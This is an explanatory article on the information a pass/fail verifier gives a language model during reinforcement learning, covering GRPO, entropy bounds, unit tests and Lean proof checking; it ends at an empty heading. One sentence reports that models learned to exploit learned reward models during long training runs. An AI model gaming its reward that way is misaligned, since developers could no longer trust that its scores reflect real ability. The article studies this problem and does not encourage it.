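# How much information a pass/fail verifier gives a model in training

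## Pass/fail verifiers and the training loops that use them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks that a program can check. Developers give a base model (the model before this training) problems in mathematics, programming or formal logic. A program marks each attempt pass or fail, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make passing attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the name. In the older technique of learning from human feedback, a second neural network, the reward model, estimates how good an answer is. The new method replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for any other, and keeps the rest of the technique.

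The verifier is the program that marks each attempt, and its verdict is a single pass or fail, even if the attempt runs to tens of thousands of words. Information theory offers a way to quantify how much a model can learn from verdicts this short.

### Three kinds of verifier

An answer checker compares the model's final answer with a stored one. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the stored answer is 5050. The model writes out its working and puts its result in a box, and the checker reads only the box. It therefore passes an attempt that reaches 5050 through bad reasoning and fails one that is sound until a mistake in the last line. DeepSeek-AI used this kind of checker for mathematics in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

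For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If the task is to sort a list, one test might input 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3, and another might input an empty list and expect an empty list. The attempt passes if every test succeeds. A handful of tests covers very few of the possible inputs, so a faulty program can pass. Verifiers can also reject correct work, as when a crude answer checker fails a correct "1/2" because its file has "0.5". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) overlooks this second kind of error and treats wrong work that passes as the only way a pass/fail verifier can go wrong.

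Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a mathematician writes both a theorem and its proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step. One example in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* is the statement 1 + 1 = 2, proved with a single tactic (Lean's term for a proof command) called "decide", which settles the statement by calculation. This proof succeeds, while the same tactic fails on the statement 1 ≠ 1. The kernel establishes that the statement as written has a valid proof, but people have to judge whether it is the statement they intended.

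The same check works on much larger proofs. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had matched its theorem against the standard statement, and several checkers besides the official kernel had accepted the proof. The extra checkers guard against bugs in any one of them, and people found a short run of such bugs that year, as Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Each checker gave the proof the same answer it gives a proof that 1 + 1 = 2.

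### One training step

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one according to those probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over the attempts it might write, and in this role it is called a policy. An episode is one complete attempt at one problem, from the prompt to the verifier's verdict.

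Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) formalize this as a decision problem in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. Each token is an action. The reward is 0 at every token except the last, where the verifier gives 1 if the text contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the model reaches the length limit before it finishes, the verifier judges the attempt at the cut-off. Because each attempt earns either 1 or 0, the average reward over many attempts at a problem is the fraction that pass. This is the pass rate, p, so raising the expected reward means raising p.

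*ReSyn* (2026) describes a training step that starts with a problem drawn from the collection. The model writes a group of attempts at the problem, which differ because it samples its output at random. The verifier marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. An update then shifts the weights slightly to make the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, and the model goes on to another problem.

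DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way, starting directly from a base model. According to the published figures, each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts each, or 512 attempts, and each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 late in the run). The run had 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

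DeepSeek-AI added an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags, so the signal was not purely pass/fail. It did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks, because it had seen other models learn to exploit them in long training runs. In the journal version of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the key ingredients were hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, and that large-scale human annotation was unnecessary.

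### Scoring attempts against their group

The update is usually a policy gradient method. Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* of a course on training language models that, for each token in an attempt, the method computes the change in the weights that would make that token more likely, then multiplies the change by a number that reflects how good the outcome was. The update makes the token more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

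What remains is to choose the scale. The raw reward is a poor choice, because a pass on a problem that the model nearly always solves deserves less notice than a pass on one that it nearly always fails. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, handles this by comparing each attempt with the others in its group. If the group has G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the scale for attempt i, called its advantage, is

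$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Take a group of 16 in which 4 attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one of the 16 passes, that attempt gets 3.87 and the failures get −0.26 each. The rare success pulls hard, and the common failures each push back a little.

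When all the attempts in a group pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) examines this property. If a problem has pass rate p, a group of G attempts contains both passes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For a pass rate of 1% and groups of 16, this is about 15%, so the model learns nothing from roughly six groups in seven.

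Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the attempt fails, a sound opening step becomes less likely along with the mistake that followed it. The difference between the two emerges only over many attempts, because sound steps appear more often in attempts that pass.

DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 attempts at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so by the later updates the model had changed slightly since generating them. GRPO therefore caps how much an update can gain from changing an attempt's probability. It also adds a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. The group average replaces the second network that the older algorithm PPO needs to predict how an attempt will turn out. Lambert estimates that this saves about 14 gigabytes of memory for a model with 7 billion weights. The original GRPO experiments scored attempts with a learned reward model, but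 the formula works the same way when the rewards are a program's verdicts.

Expert iteration, the other main kind of loop, discards the failed attempts and trains the model to imitate the ones that passed. *DeepSeekMath* points out that this update does not penalize wrong attempts and reinforces all correct ones equally.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A bit is the information gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss. Unlikely results carry more information than likely ones: a result with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits. With a biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries only 0.15 bits, since anybody would have guessed it, while tails carries 3.32. Weight each figure by how often it occurs and the average comes to 0.47 bits. This average is the entropy of the toss. For any yes/no result that is yes with probability p, it is

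$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a yes/no result with probability p of yes is highest, at 1 bit, when p = 0.5, and zero when the result is certain. A verifier's pass/fail verdict is such a result, with p equal to the pass rate.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a result is. Mutual information measures how much that result reveals about something else. Put the fair coin and the biased coin in a bag, draw one without looking, and toss it once. Overall, heads comes up 70% of the time, so the toss has an entropy of 0.88 bits. But most of this is the luck of the toss. A person who knew which coin it was would still be unsure of the result, by 1 bit for the fair coin and 0.47 for the biased one, or 0.73 on average. The difference of 0.15 bits is the mutual information between the toss and the identity of the coin. In symbols, with X for the coin and Y for the toss,

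$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Further tosses of the same coin add evidence, though the total can never exceed 1 bit, because 1 bit is all it takes to say which of two equally likely coins came out of the bag.

### What enters from outside

The model wrote the attempts itself, generating every token from its weights and random numbers. During training, only the problems and the verdicts come from outside the model, and the problems don't indicate whether an attempt is right or wrong. So the 5.3 million long attempts behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero seem like a poor measure of what that model could have learned about mathematics from the outside world.

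The data processing inequality makes this exact. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) states it in its standard form, that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). In the bag example, suppose someone who saw only the toss writes ten pages about it, with calculations and restatements. However clever those pages are, a reader can't learn more than 0.15 bits from them about which coin it was.

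The proof takes a few lines. There are two ways to break down the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X:

$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z)$$

Z depends only on Y and random noise, so it gives no further information about X once Y is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y).

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies this to models that train on their own output. Let X be whatever makes answers to the task correct, Zₜ the model's weights after t rounds, and Zₜ₊₁ the weights after one more. If the model writes text and then trains on it with no outside signal, information about X can reach the new weights only through the old ones. The new weights therefore hold at most as much information about X as the old ones did, which is written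 I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ). Longer attempts do not raise this limit, and neither does more randomness in the sampling, because the random numbers are unrelated to X.

In practice, a closed loop tends to lose some information. Li and colleagues trained a model on its own earlier judgements of whether answers met a user's requirements. The answers stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer each round until it rejected nearly all of them. This is a single case, reported briefly from work in progress, but it shows a kind of drift that nothing inside a closed loop can correct.

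A verifier opens the loop. If S stands for its verdicts, the bound becomes

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t)$$

The added term is the information the verdicts provide about correct answers beyond what the weights already contain. It is an upper limit on what the model gains, and an inefficient update may capture only part of it. Random sampling is now also useful because it produces varied attempts for the verifier to distinguish.

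The inequality, and anything built on it, counts information without accounting for the work needed to use it. Zenil and colleagues stress that, for a system with finite computing power, a different representation or search procedure can make information that was already present usable. A model might hold two facts that together settle a problem but fail to combine them within one attempt, and practice could fix that without adding new facts. A jump in test scores, such as the one from 15.6% to 77.9%, therefore doesn't directly measure how many bits the verdicts supplied.

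## How many bits one verdict can carry

The bound for a model trained with a verifier contains the term I(X;S | Zₜ), the information that the verdicts add. This term can't exceed the verdicts' entropy, because the mutual information between a verdict and any other variable is the verdict's entropy minus a conditional entropy, which can't be negative. For one attempt at a problem with pass rate p, the limit is the binary entropy H(p).

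The slope of H(p) is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is positive when p is below 0.5 and negative when it is above. The ceiling therefore peaks at 1 bit, when the model passes half the time. It falls symmetrically on either side, so it is equally low for a problem the model solves 90% of the time and one it solves 10% of the time.

The average hides a large difference between a pass, which carries log₂(1/p) bits, and a failure, which carries log₂(1/(1 − p)).

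| Pass rate | Bits if the attempt passes | Bits if it fails | Average, H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

The second column also gives the value of being told the right answer. If a problem has one right answer and the model gives it with probability p, learning that answer is worth log₂(1/p) bits. A pass is worth the same, because it confirms that the model's answer is right. But a person who supplies answers delivers those bits every time. At a pass rate of 0.001, a verifier delivers 10 bits about once in a thousand attempts and almost none from each failure, so it averages about 870 times less information per attempt than the person.

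These figures apply when the pass rate p is known before the attempt. Someone who knew nothing about the pass rate would find the first few verdicts more surprising, but part of what they learned would be the pass rate itself.

### Guessing a number

Suppose a model has to guess a number from 1 to 100, and the only reply is "right" or "wrong". Identifying the number takes 6.64 bits, and the first reply carries 0.08 bits on average, because a wrong guess rules out only one of the 100 candidates. A model that never repeats a guess needs about 50 guesses on average, while one that keeps no record of its guesses needs 100.

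A yes/no reply can carry a full bit when both answers are equally likely. A player looking for a number from 1 to 100 who could ask questions like "Is it above 50?" would get about one bit from each reply and need at most seven questions, since 2⁷ is 128. Guessing a single number yields much less information, because the reply is nearly always no. A model training on hard problems has the same limitation, because it can only submit attempts and nearly all of them fail.

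Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, proposed a test along these lines in *Tinker*, a call for community projects, and *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes one. Its author trained a small neural network to produce a fixed number chosen at random from N possibilities, with ten runs per setting. The network learned the number in 2 episodes for every N when it was trained on the correct answer. With a reward that showed only whether its output was right, it took 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500.

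These counts don't support the author's claim that the network did slightly better than random search. The author bases the claim on fitting the counts with N to the power 0.89, an exponent below 1, but each count is larger than N, the average number of blind guesses needed to hit the number once. The network probably needed several hits before it gave the number reliably. The author also tried the game with a language model, but only 3 of 120 runs succeeded, apparently because of poor settings. The result illustrates the arithmetic in a toy case but doesn't measure how language models learn.

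### When a whole group agrees

If the model makes G attempts at a problem, the verdicts together carry at most G × H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of one verdict at pass rate p. For 16 attempts, the limit is 16 bits at a pass rate of 0.5 and 1.3 bits at 0.01.

An answer checker often supplies less than one bit per verdict, because it has to give the same verdict to any two attempts that end in the same answer. Suppose 16 attempts at a problem with a single right answer end in only three different answers. Either one of the three is right or none is, which leaves four possibilities, so the 16 verdicts together can reveal at most 2 bits about the right answer.

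GRPO, the group-average method, also discards some of the information, because it learns nothing from a group whose verdicts all agree. At a pass rate of 0.01, this happens in about 85% of groups of 16. Sixteen failures on such a problem carry only 0.23 bits, so the discarded groups hold only about 15% of all the information in the verdicts. But they waste about 85% of the computing time, since the model has to write all 16 attempts before anybody can see that the verdicts agree. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the weights may still shift a little if training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, but that penalty holds no information about which attempts were right.

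Two studies measured how common such groups are. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on about 38,000 competition-style mathematics problems drawn at random. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated the share of such groups from Llama-3.1-8B's published pass rates on 215,608 problems.

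| Attempts per group | Koyluoglu: groups that all agree | Bay and Yearick: groups that all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 59% |
| 8 | 48% | 44% |
| 16 | 37% | 32% |
| 32 | 31% | 23% |
| 64 | not measured | 17% |

The benefit of larger groups of attempts grows slowly because the problems vary so much in difficulty. Before training, Koyluoglu's model failed all eight attempts on 34% of its problems and passed all eight on another 17%. Doubling the number of attempts helps little on a problem the model almost never solves, and not at all on one it cannot solve.

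### Picking problems and sharing out attempts

The most direct remedy is to train on problems of medium difficulty. In groups of eight attempts, the chance of getting both passes and failures is 99.2% at a pass rate of 0.5 but only 33.7% at 0.05 or 0.95, according to *ThinkPrior* (2026), which tries to estimate difficulty before the model attempts a problem. The usable range is fairly wide, since the chance is at least 83.2% for any pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *DRIFT* (2026).

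Nobody knows the pass rates in advance, and they change as the model learns. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, deals with this by generating groups of attempts, dropping any group whose verdicts all agree, and continuing until it has a full batch. Koyluoglu's method instead predicts which problems will get mixed verdicts. It sorts the problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right, and keeps a running estimate of how much the verdicts vary within each bin. It then draws mostly from the bins with the most variation, but occasionally tries the others in case the model has improved on them.

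With eight problems per step and eight attempts at each, random selection raised the model's score on held-out problems from 37.5% before training to 40.2%. Filtering the problems once at the start gave 41.2%, and the nine-bin method gave 42.3%. DAPO reached 42.5%, but it generated 137 attempts per step, while the others used 64. Across the ten combinations of batch and group size Koyluoglu tried, the best score was 41.6% with random selection and 42.9% with the nine bins.

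The experiment gives little support for crediting these gains to the extra information in each batch, because more usable verdicts did not reliably lead to more learning. The nine-bin method removed between 55% and 96% of the groups whose verdicts were all the same, and the share it removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. In the setting where it removed 96%, accuracy rose by 0.9 points. In two settings where it removed about 56%, accuracy rose by 2.1 points in one and fell by 1.4 in the other. The variety of difficulty within a step predicted the gain much better, though raising that variety directly helped less than the correlation had suggested. These correlations are rough because they come from ten settings with two runs each.

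Dropping the hard problems also removes the ones the model has yet to learn. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept them and gave them more attempts. At a pass rate of 0.01, it takes 100 attempts on average to get both a pass and a failure, and 229 for a 90% chance of getting both. The method keeps the total number of attempts fixed and moves them from problems that need only a few to problems that need many, up to 93 for a single problem. This raised the share of attempts that contributed to an update by 20–40% and average benchmark scores by about 2 to 4 points. Ordinary GRPO would have needed about twice the computation to match it. But at the end of training, the model still failed every attempt at 3,596 of the 17,917 training problems, compared with 3,793 under ordinary GRPO. It had solved 577 of those 3,596 at least once earlier in training.

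Trainers can also adjust the difficulty of a single problem. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the opening of a reference solution to bring the pass rate closer to a half. A longer token limit has a similar effect, because some attempts fail only by running out of tokens. In *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) found that learning was most efficient when the limit was 1.5 to 2 times the average length the model needed to reach a correct solution. Their theory assumes extra reward for early solutions, so it doesn't apply exactly to pass/fail rewards.

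A mixed group, one with both passes and failures, can still contain no example of a rare correct method. Suppose half of a model's attempts pass, and 2% of all its attempts use a rare but correct method. A formula from Plyusov and colleagues puts the chance that a group is mixed but lacks the rare method at 48% for groups of two, 84% for groups of eight and 8% for groups of 128. Training on such a group strengthens the common method and can make the rare one less likely. Giving less weight to groups with many passes reduced this effect. With groups of eight, it raised the share of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-weight model could solve at least once in 256 tries from 64.1% to 70.3%.

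### Bits per sample and bits per token

Two calculations, one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and one by the philosopher Toby Ord, have drawn wide attention to how little information a verdict carries. Both compare verdicts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the counting but argues that the few bits a verdict carries are directly relevant to the task.

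Patel calculates the bits a developer gets per unit of computation by multiplying samples per unit of computation by bits per sample. Verdicts provide few samples because a whole episode produces only one. To isolate bits per sample, Patel considers a one-token answer from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. An untrained model passes about once in 100,000 attempts. Showing it the right token gives it 16.6 bits, while a verdict on its guess gives it 0.00018 bits on average.

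Patel then assumes that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation, as the usual scaling trends suggest. Raising the pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 100% takes five such improvements, and a verdict carries more than half a bit only during the last one. This applies to a model that starts from nothing and learns from verdicts alone, whereas developers start from a base model and choose their problems. Koyluoglu's model passed 39% of its attempts on randomly drawn problems, although a verdict carried little information on half of those problems.

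The comparison is also wrong at high pass rates. The right answer must carry at least as much information as the verdict, because anyone who has the attempt and the right answer can work out the verdict. But at p = 0.9, the formulas give 0.47 bits for the verdict and only 0.15 for the right answer. The 0.47 is an average over passes and failures, while the 0.15 covers only the case where the model's most likely answer is right. Averaged over both cases, the right answer also carries at least 0.47 bits. This correction makes no practical difference at the low pass rates that matter most to Patel's argument.

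In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Ord estimates how many bits of information each token of training text provides. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 because some tokens are far more common than others, and to about 3 for a model well into pre-training, which can predict much of the next token from the text before it. As a check, Ord assumes GPT-4 has about a trillion weights and ten trillion tokens of training text, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token. On these figures, the model had room for the information but may not have absorbed it.

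For training on verdicts, Ord starts from DeepSeek-R1, whose first version used about 12,000 tokens on a competition problem and whose later version used 23,000. At that length, the model gets less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For long agent tasks, Ord guesses that an episode takes a million output tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens. Compared with 3 bits per token, these figures imply a gap of 30,000 to 3 million times. Ord's own summary gives a more cautious range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times.

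The estimate assumes one pass/fail verdict per episode and a pass rate of one half, at which a verdict carries the most information. The episode lengths are partly guesswork, since the leading companies rarely publish them. Both sides of the comparison are upper limits, and Ord warns that a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning.

The totals are small by any of these counts. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits. The 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero provide at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

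### Why a long gradient does not carry more

Each update changes millions or billions of weights. The gradient lists those changes, with one number for each weight being trained, so it seems odd that it should carry only one bit.

The policy gradient for a single attempt is (1 − b) × s if the attempt passes and −b × s if it fails, where s is the change in the weights that would make the attempt more likely and b is the average reward, fixed beforehand. The training program can calculate both possible gradients from the model and the attempt before the verifier runs, and the verdict only selects between them. For someone who already has the model and the attempt, the gradient therefore can't hold more information about the right answer than the verdict does, by the data processing inequality.

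The same reasoning covers a group. Bay and Yearick show that if k of G attempts pass, GRPO's update for that problem is exactly

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}\right)$$

where s̄₊ is the average of s over the passing attempts and s̄₋ the average over the failing ones. The formula leaves out the cap on updates and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The fraction in front sets the length of the step. For a group of 16, it is 0.5 when eight attempts pass, 0.24 when one does, and zero when they all agree. The verdicts enter only by sorting the attempts into two piles. There are 2¹⁶ ways to sort 16 attempts, so the verdicts can't contribute more than 16 bits, however many weights the model has.

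The gradient holds a great deal of information about the attempt, including the random choices that went into it, but all of this came from the model, which wrote the attempt. The verdict's one bit can still change the model's behaviour a good deal if it happens to select a useful direction. The size of that change doesn't measure how much information the verdict carried.

### What lifts the ceiling

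A pass/fail verdict can carry at most 1 bit because it has only two possible values. A reward with R levels can carry up to log₂ R bits, so a whole-number score from 0 to 10 could carry up to about 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number has a theoretical ceiling of 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

For code, unit tests produce more information than a single pass/fail verdict conveys. Ten tests reported separately could carry up to 10 bits, though in practice they carry less, because a program that crashes immediately fails all ten. The training method also has to use the results separately, because adding them into a score from 0 to 10 lowers the limit to about 3.5 bits. A proof assistant can likewise give feedback on each step of a proof.

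Extra bits help only if they steer the model toward the right goal. The number-guessing experiment also tested a reward for getting close. With N = 10, the network needed 7,004 episodes to learn the number with this reward, compared with 19 when it was told only right or wrong. With N = 100 or 500, it still had not learned the number after 10,000 episodes. The author's explanation is that near misses earned enough reward for the network to settle on them. This is one small experiment, and a better-designed reward might have worked.

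A much larger increase comes from a second model, the teacher, which scores every token. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the model in training (the student) writes an attempt, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token given the ones before it. A token is penalized if the teacher gives it a much lower probability than the student did. An attempt of N tokens produces N scores, so the maximum information grows with the length of the attempt, while the maximum for a verdict stays fixed. The scores can also locate a mistake. In one example, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The phrases that led to the error were penalized, but the wrong answer at the end was not, because it followed predictably from the earlier text.

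The company tested the difference by training a base model on verdicts, then using the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 updates, compared with 70 for training on verdicts. It used 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because it could learn from shorter attempts and smaller batches. But the teacher had itself improved by training on verdicts, so its scores could only pass on faster what the base model and those verdicts had supplied.

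*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses the same model as both student and teacher, but the teacher also sees a verified solution to the problem. On mathematics benchmarks, this method needed 4 to 8 times fewer tokens than GRPO. The additional information comes from the written solution, which somebody has to provide for every problem.

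## What the verdict is information about

The limit H(p) depends only on how often the model passes, so at a given pass rate it is the same for an answer checker, a set of unit tests and Lean, although their verdicts are about different things. Information is always about some unknown. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) takes the unknown to be the environment in which a learner acts, and describes it with probabilities because the learner's designer is uncertain about it. In training on verdicts, the model wrote the attempt itself, so the unknown must be whatever else the verdict depends on.

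### An answer checker can reveal only its key

An answer checker's verdict depends on the model's answer and the stored one. All the verdicts together can't provide more information about the answer key than the key contains, because mutual information with the key can't exceed its entropy.

If a training set has 10,000 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, all equally likely at the start, each stored answer holds log₂ 1000, or 9.97 bits, and the whole answer key holds about 100,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes. The verdicts can give at most that much information about the key, however many episodes the developer runs. This would be true even of a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which had 5.3 million verdicts. Extra checkers would not raise this limit. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that verifiers which all rely on the same evidence can't support a more reliable decision than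 that evidence does.

The cap is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, because most of the bits counted there are not about the stored answer. If a model passes half its attempts at a problem, each verdict carries one bit, so 1,000 attempts yield 1,000 bits, but the answer holds only 10. After the first pass, anyone who kept a record knows the stored answer and can mark every later attempt without the checker. Later verdicts are unpredictable only because the model samples its answers at random.

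Blind guessing gets nowhere near the cap in a run of ordinary length. Zenil and colleagues work out how much a searcher learns by looking for a hidden item in b of n places. The same formula covers b different guesses at one of n possible answers:

$$I = \log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

With 1,000 possible answers, checking 32 different guesses gives an average of 0.36 bits of information about which one is correct. Checking 500 gives 5.5 bits, and getting all 9.97 bits takes 999 guesses. A bound in Yueksel (2026), *Verification with Transfer*, limits a blind guesser to at most a 3.3% chance of finding the right answer after those 32 verdicts and one final unchecked guess.

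A trained model guesses far better than this, so it has less left to learn from the answer key. If it rightly gives one answer a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999, the stored answer gives it 6 bits of information instead of 10.

### Unit tests can reveal choices that the task leaves open

Unit tests check a sample of what the developer wants the program to do. Some of that behavior follows from the task description, as when the task is to sort a list, but some can be arbitrary. Suppose the task is to round prices to the nearest whole number, and the description doesn't mention prices that end in .50. One common convention rounds 2.50 up to 3, and another rounds it to the nearest even number, which is 2. The model can't infer which one the developer used in the tests. If a program is otherwise correct, the verdict reveals the convention, so it carries up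 to 1 bit about a fact outside the model.

When an attempt involves several choices, pass/fail verdicts reveal the correct ones slowly. If there are ten independent yes/no choices and only one of the 1,024 combinations passes, a model that starts with no idea which one it is might need 1,023 verdicts to be sure, although the answer contains only 10 bits of information. If the model got a separate test result for each choice, a single attempt could reveal all ten.

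Once the model has found the right combination, further verdicts give it no more information about those choices. The model also can't learn from verdicts, however many it gets, what the developer wanted for untested inputs, because two programs that agree on every tested input always get the same verdict.

### Lean's kernel holds no facts about the problem

Lean's kernel has no stored answers or hidden tests. *What is the kernel?*, a technical description of the program, lists its parts, including ways to represent names, expressions and declarations, and operations that find an expression's type or check whether two expressions are equal by definition. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, a proof that the kernel accepts follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the files it imports. Anyone with the files can read all of these.

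Anyone can therefore reproduce the verdict, as many people did with Alpöge's proof. Sutherland (2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*) found that the proof's five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that one independent kernel accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

Entropy and mutual information, as Claude Shannon defined them, take no account of how long a calculation takes. By these measures, Lean's verdict has an entropy of zero once the statement, the proof and the rules are known:

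$$H(\text{verdict} \mid \text{statement, proof, rules}) = 0$$

A reasoner with unlimited computing time would learn nothing from the kernel, because it could apply the rules itself. It would not need the model's attempts either, since it could try every possible proof in order of length until it found one that worked.

The same argument applies to the bound for a training loop. Apart from random numbers, the weights and the problem determine the attempt, and the attempt and the problem determine the verdict. Lean's verdicts therefore add no Shannon information to what the weights and the problem statements already contain.

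A bug can make a kernel depart from its rules, and its verdict then gives some information about the kernel program. Running extra checkers guards against this but adds no information about the theorem. Breitner counts 36 such checkers in a public collection.

By the same strict standard, even a correct answer key for mathematics problems is not outside information. A reasoner with unlimited time could work out every answer from the problems alone, such as the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and would learn from the checker only where the key was wrong. The figure of 100,000 bits applies to a reader who can't work out the answers. A key of past election results would be outside information, because the results don't follow from the questions.

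### Why a limited reasoner still learns

Shannon's measures give an odd result when learning depends on computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and a short learning algorithm. By Shannon's measures it learned little or nothing, yet it ended up with megabytes of information in its weights. The paper attributes this mismatch to the assumption that the reader of a message has unlimited computing power.

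Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that assumption with a set 𝒱 of prediction methods that the reader is able to run. Their definition starts with the reader's uncertainty about Y after seeing X:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

Here f[x](y) is the probability that method f gives to the outcome y after seeing x. The formula averages the surprise over all cases and uses the best method in the set. The usable information that X provides about Y is the resulting drop in uncertainty:

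$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The symbol ∅ means the reader sees nothing. The set of methods must let the reader ignore X, so seeing X can never make the best prediction worse. If the set contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

One example is a batch of encrypted messages from an opponent. They have as much mutual information with the opponent's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But they contain almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the code, and decrypting them gives that reader more. Computation can therefore create usable information, but by the data processing inequality it can't create mutual information.

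Lean's verdict works in a similar way. Let X be a statement with an attempted proof, and let Y be the verdict. The Shannon uncertainty H(Y | X) is zero because X determines Y. But suppose that 10% of the attempts pass and the model can't tell which. Its best prediction is a 10% chance of passing each time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per attempt for the verdict to remove. Now suppose the model can sort its attempts into two equal groups, one in which 18% pass and one in which 2% pass. Its average uncertainty falls to 0.41 bits. If it could check every step itself, its uncertainty would be zero and the verdict would give it no information.

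Verdicts can also remain useful to a model after they have revealed the whole answer key. Even if the answer 5050 is already known, verdicts on further attempts can show which methods tend to reach it. A reasoner with unlimited time could calculate this from the model's weights and the key, but the model has to find out by trying.

Computation doesn't always produce something a model can learn. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a row of on/off cells. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned a simple pattern. Under rule 30 they made no progress, and under rule 54 they kept improving as training continued. The programs for the three rules were very similar and needed the same amount of computation. A long series of verdicts could likewise contain a pattern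 the model can learn, or look like noise to it.

### How much of the delivered information a model uses

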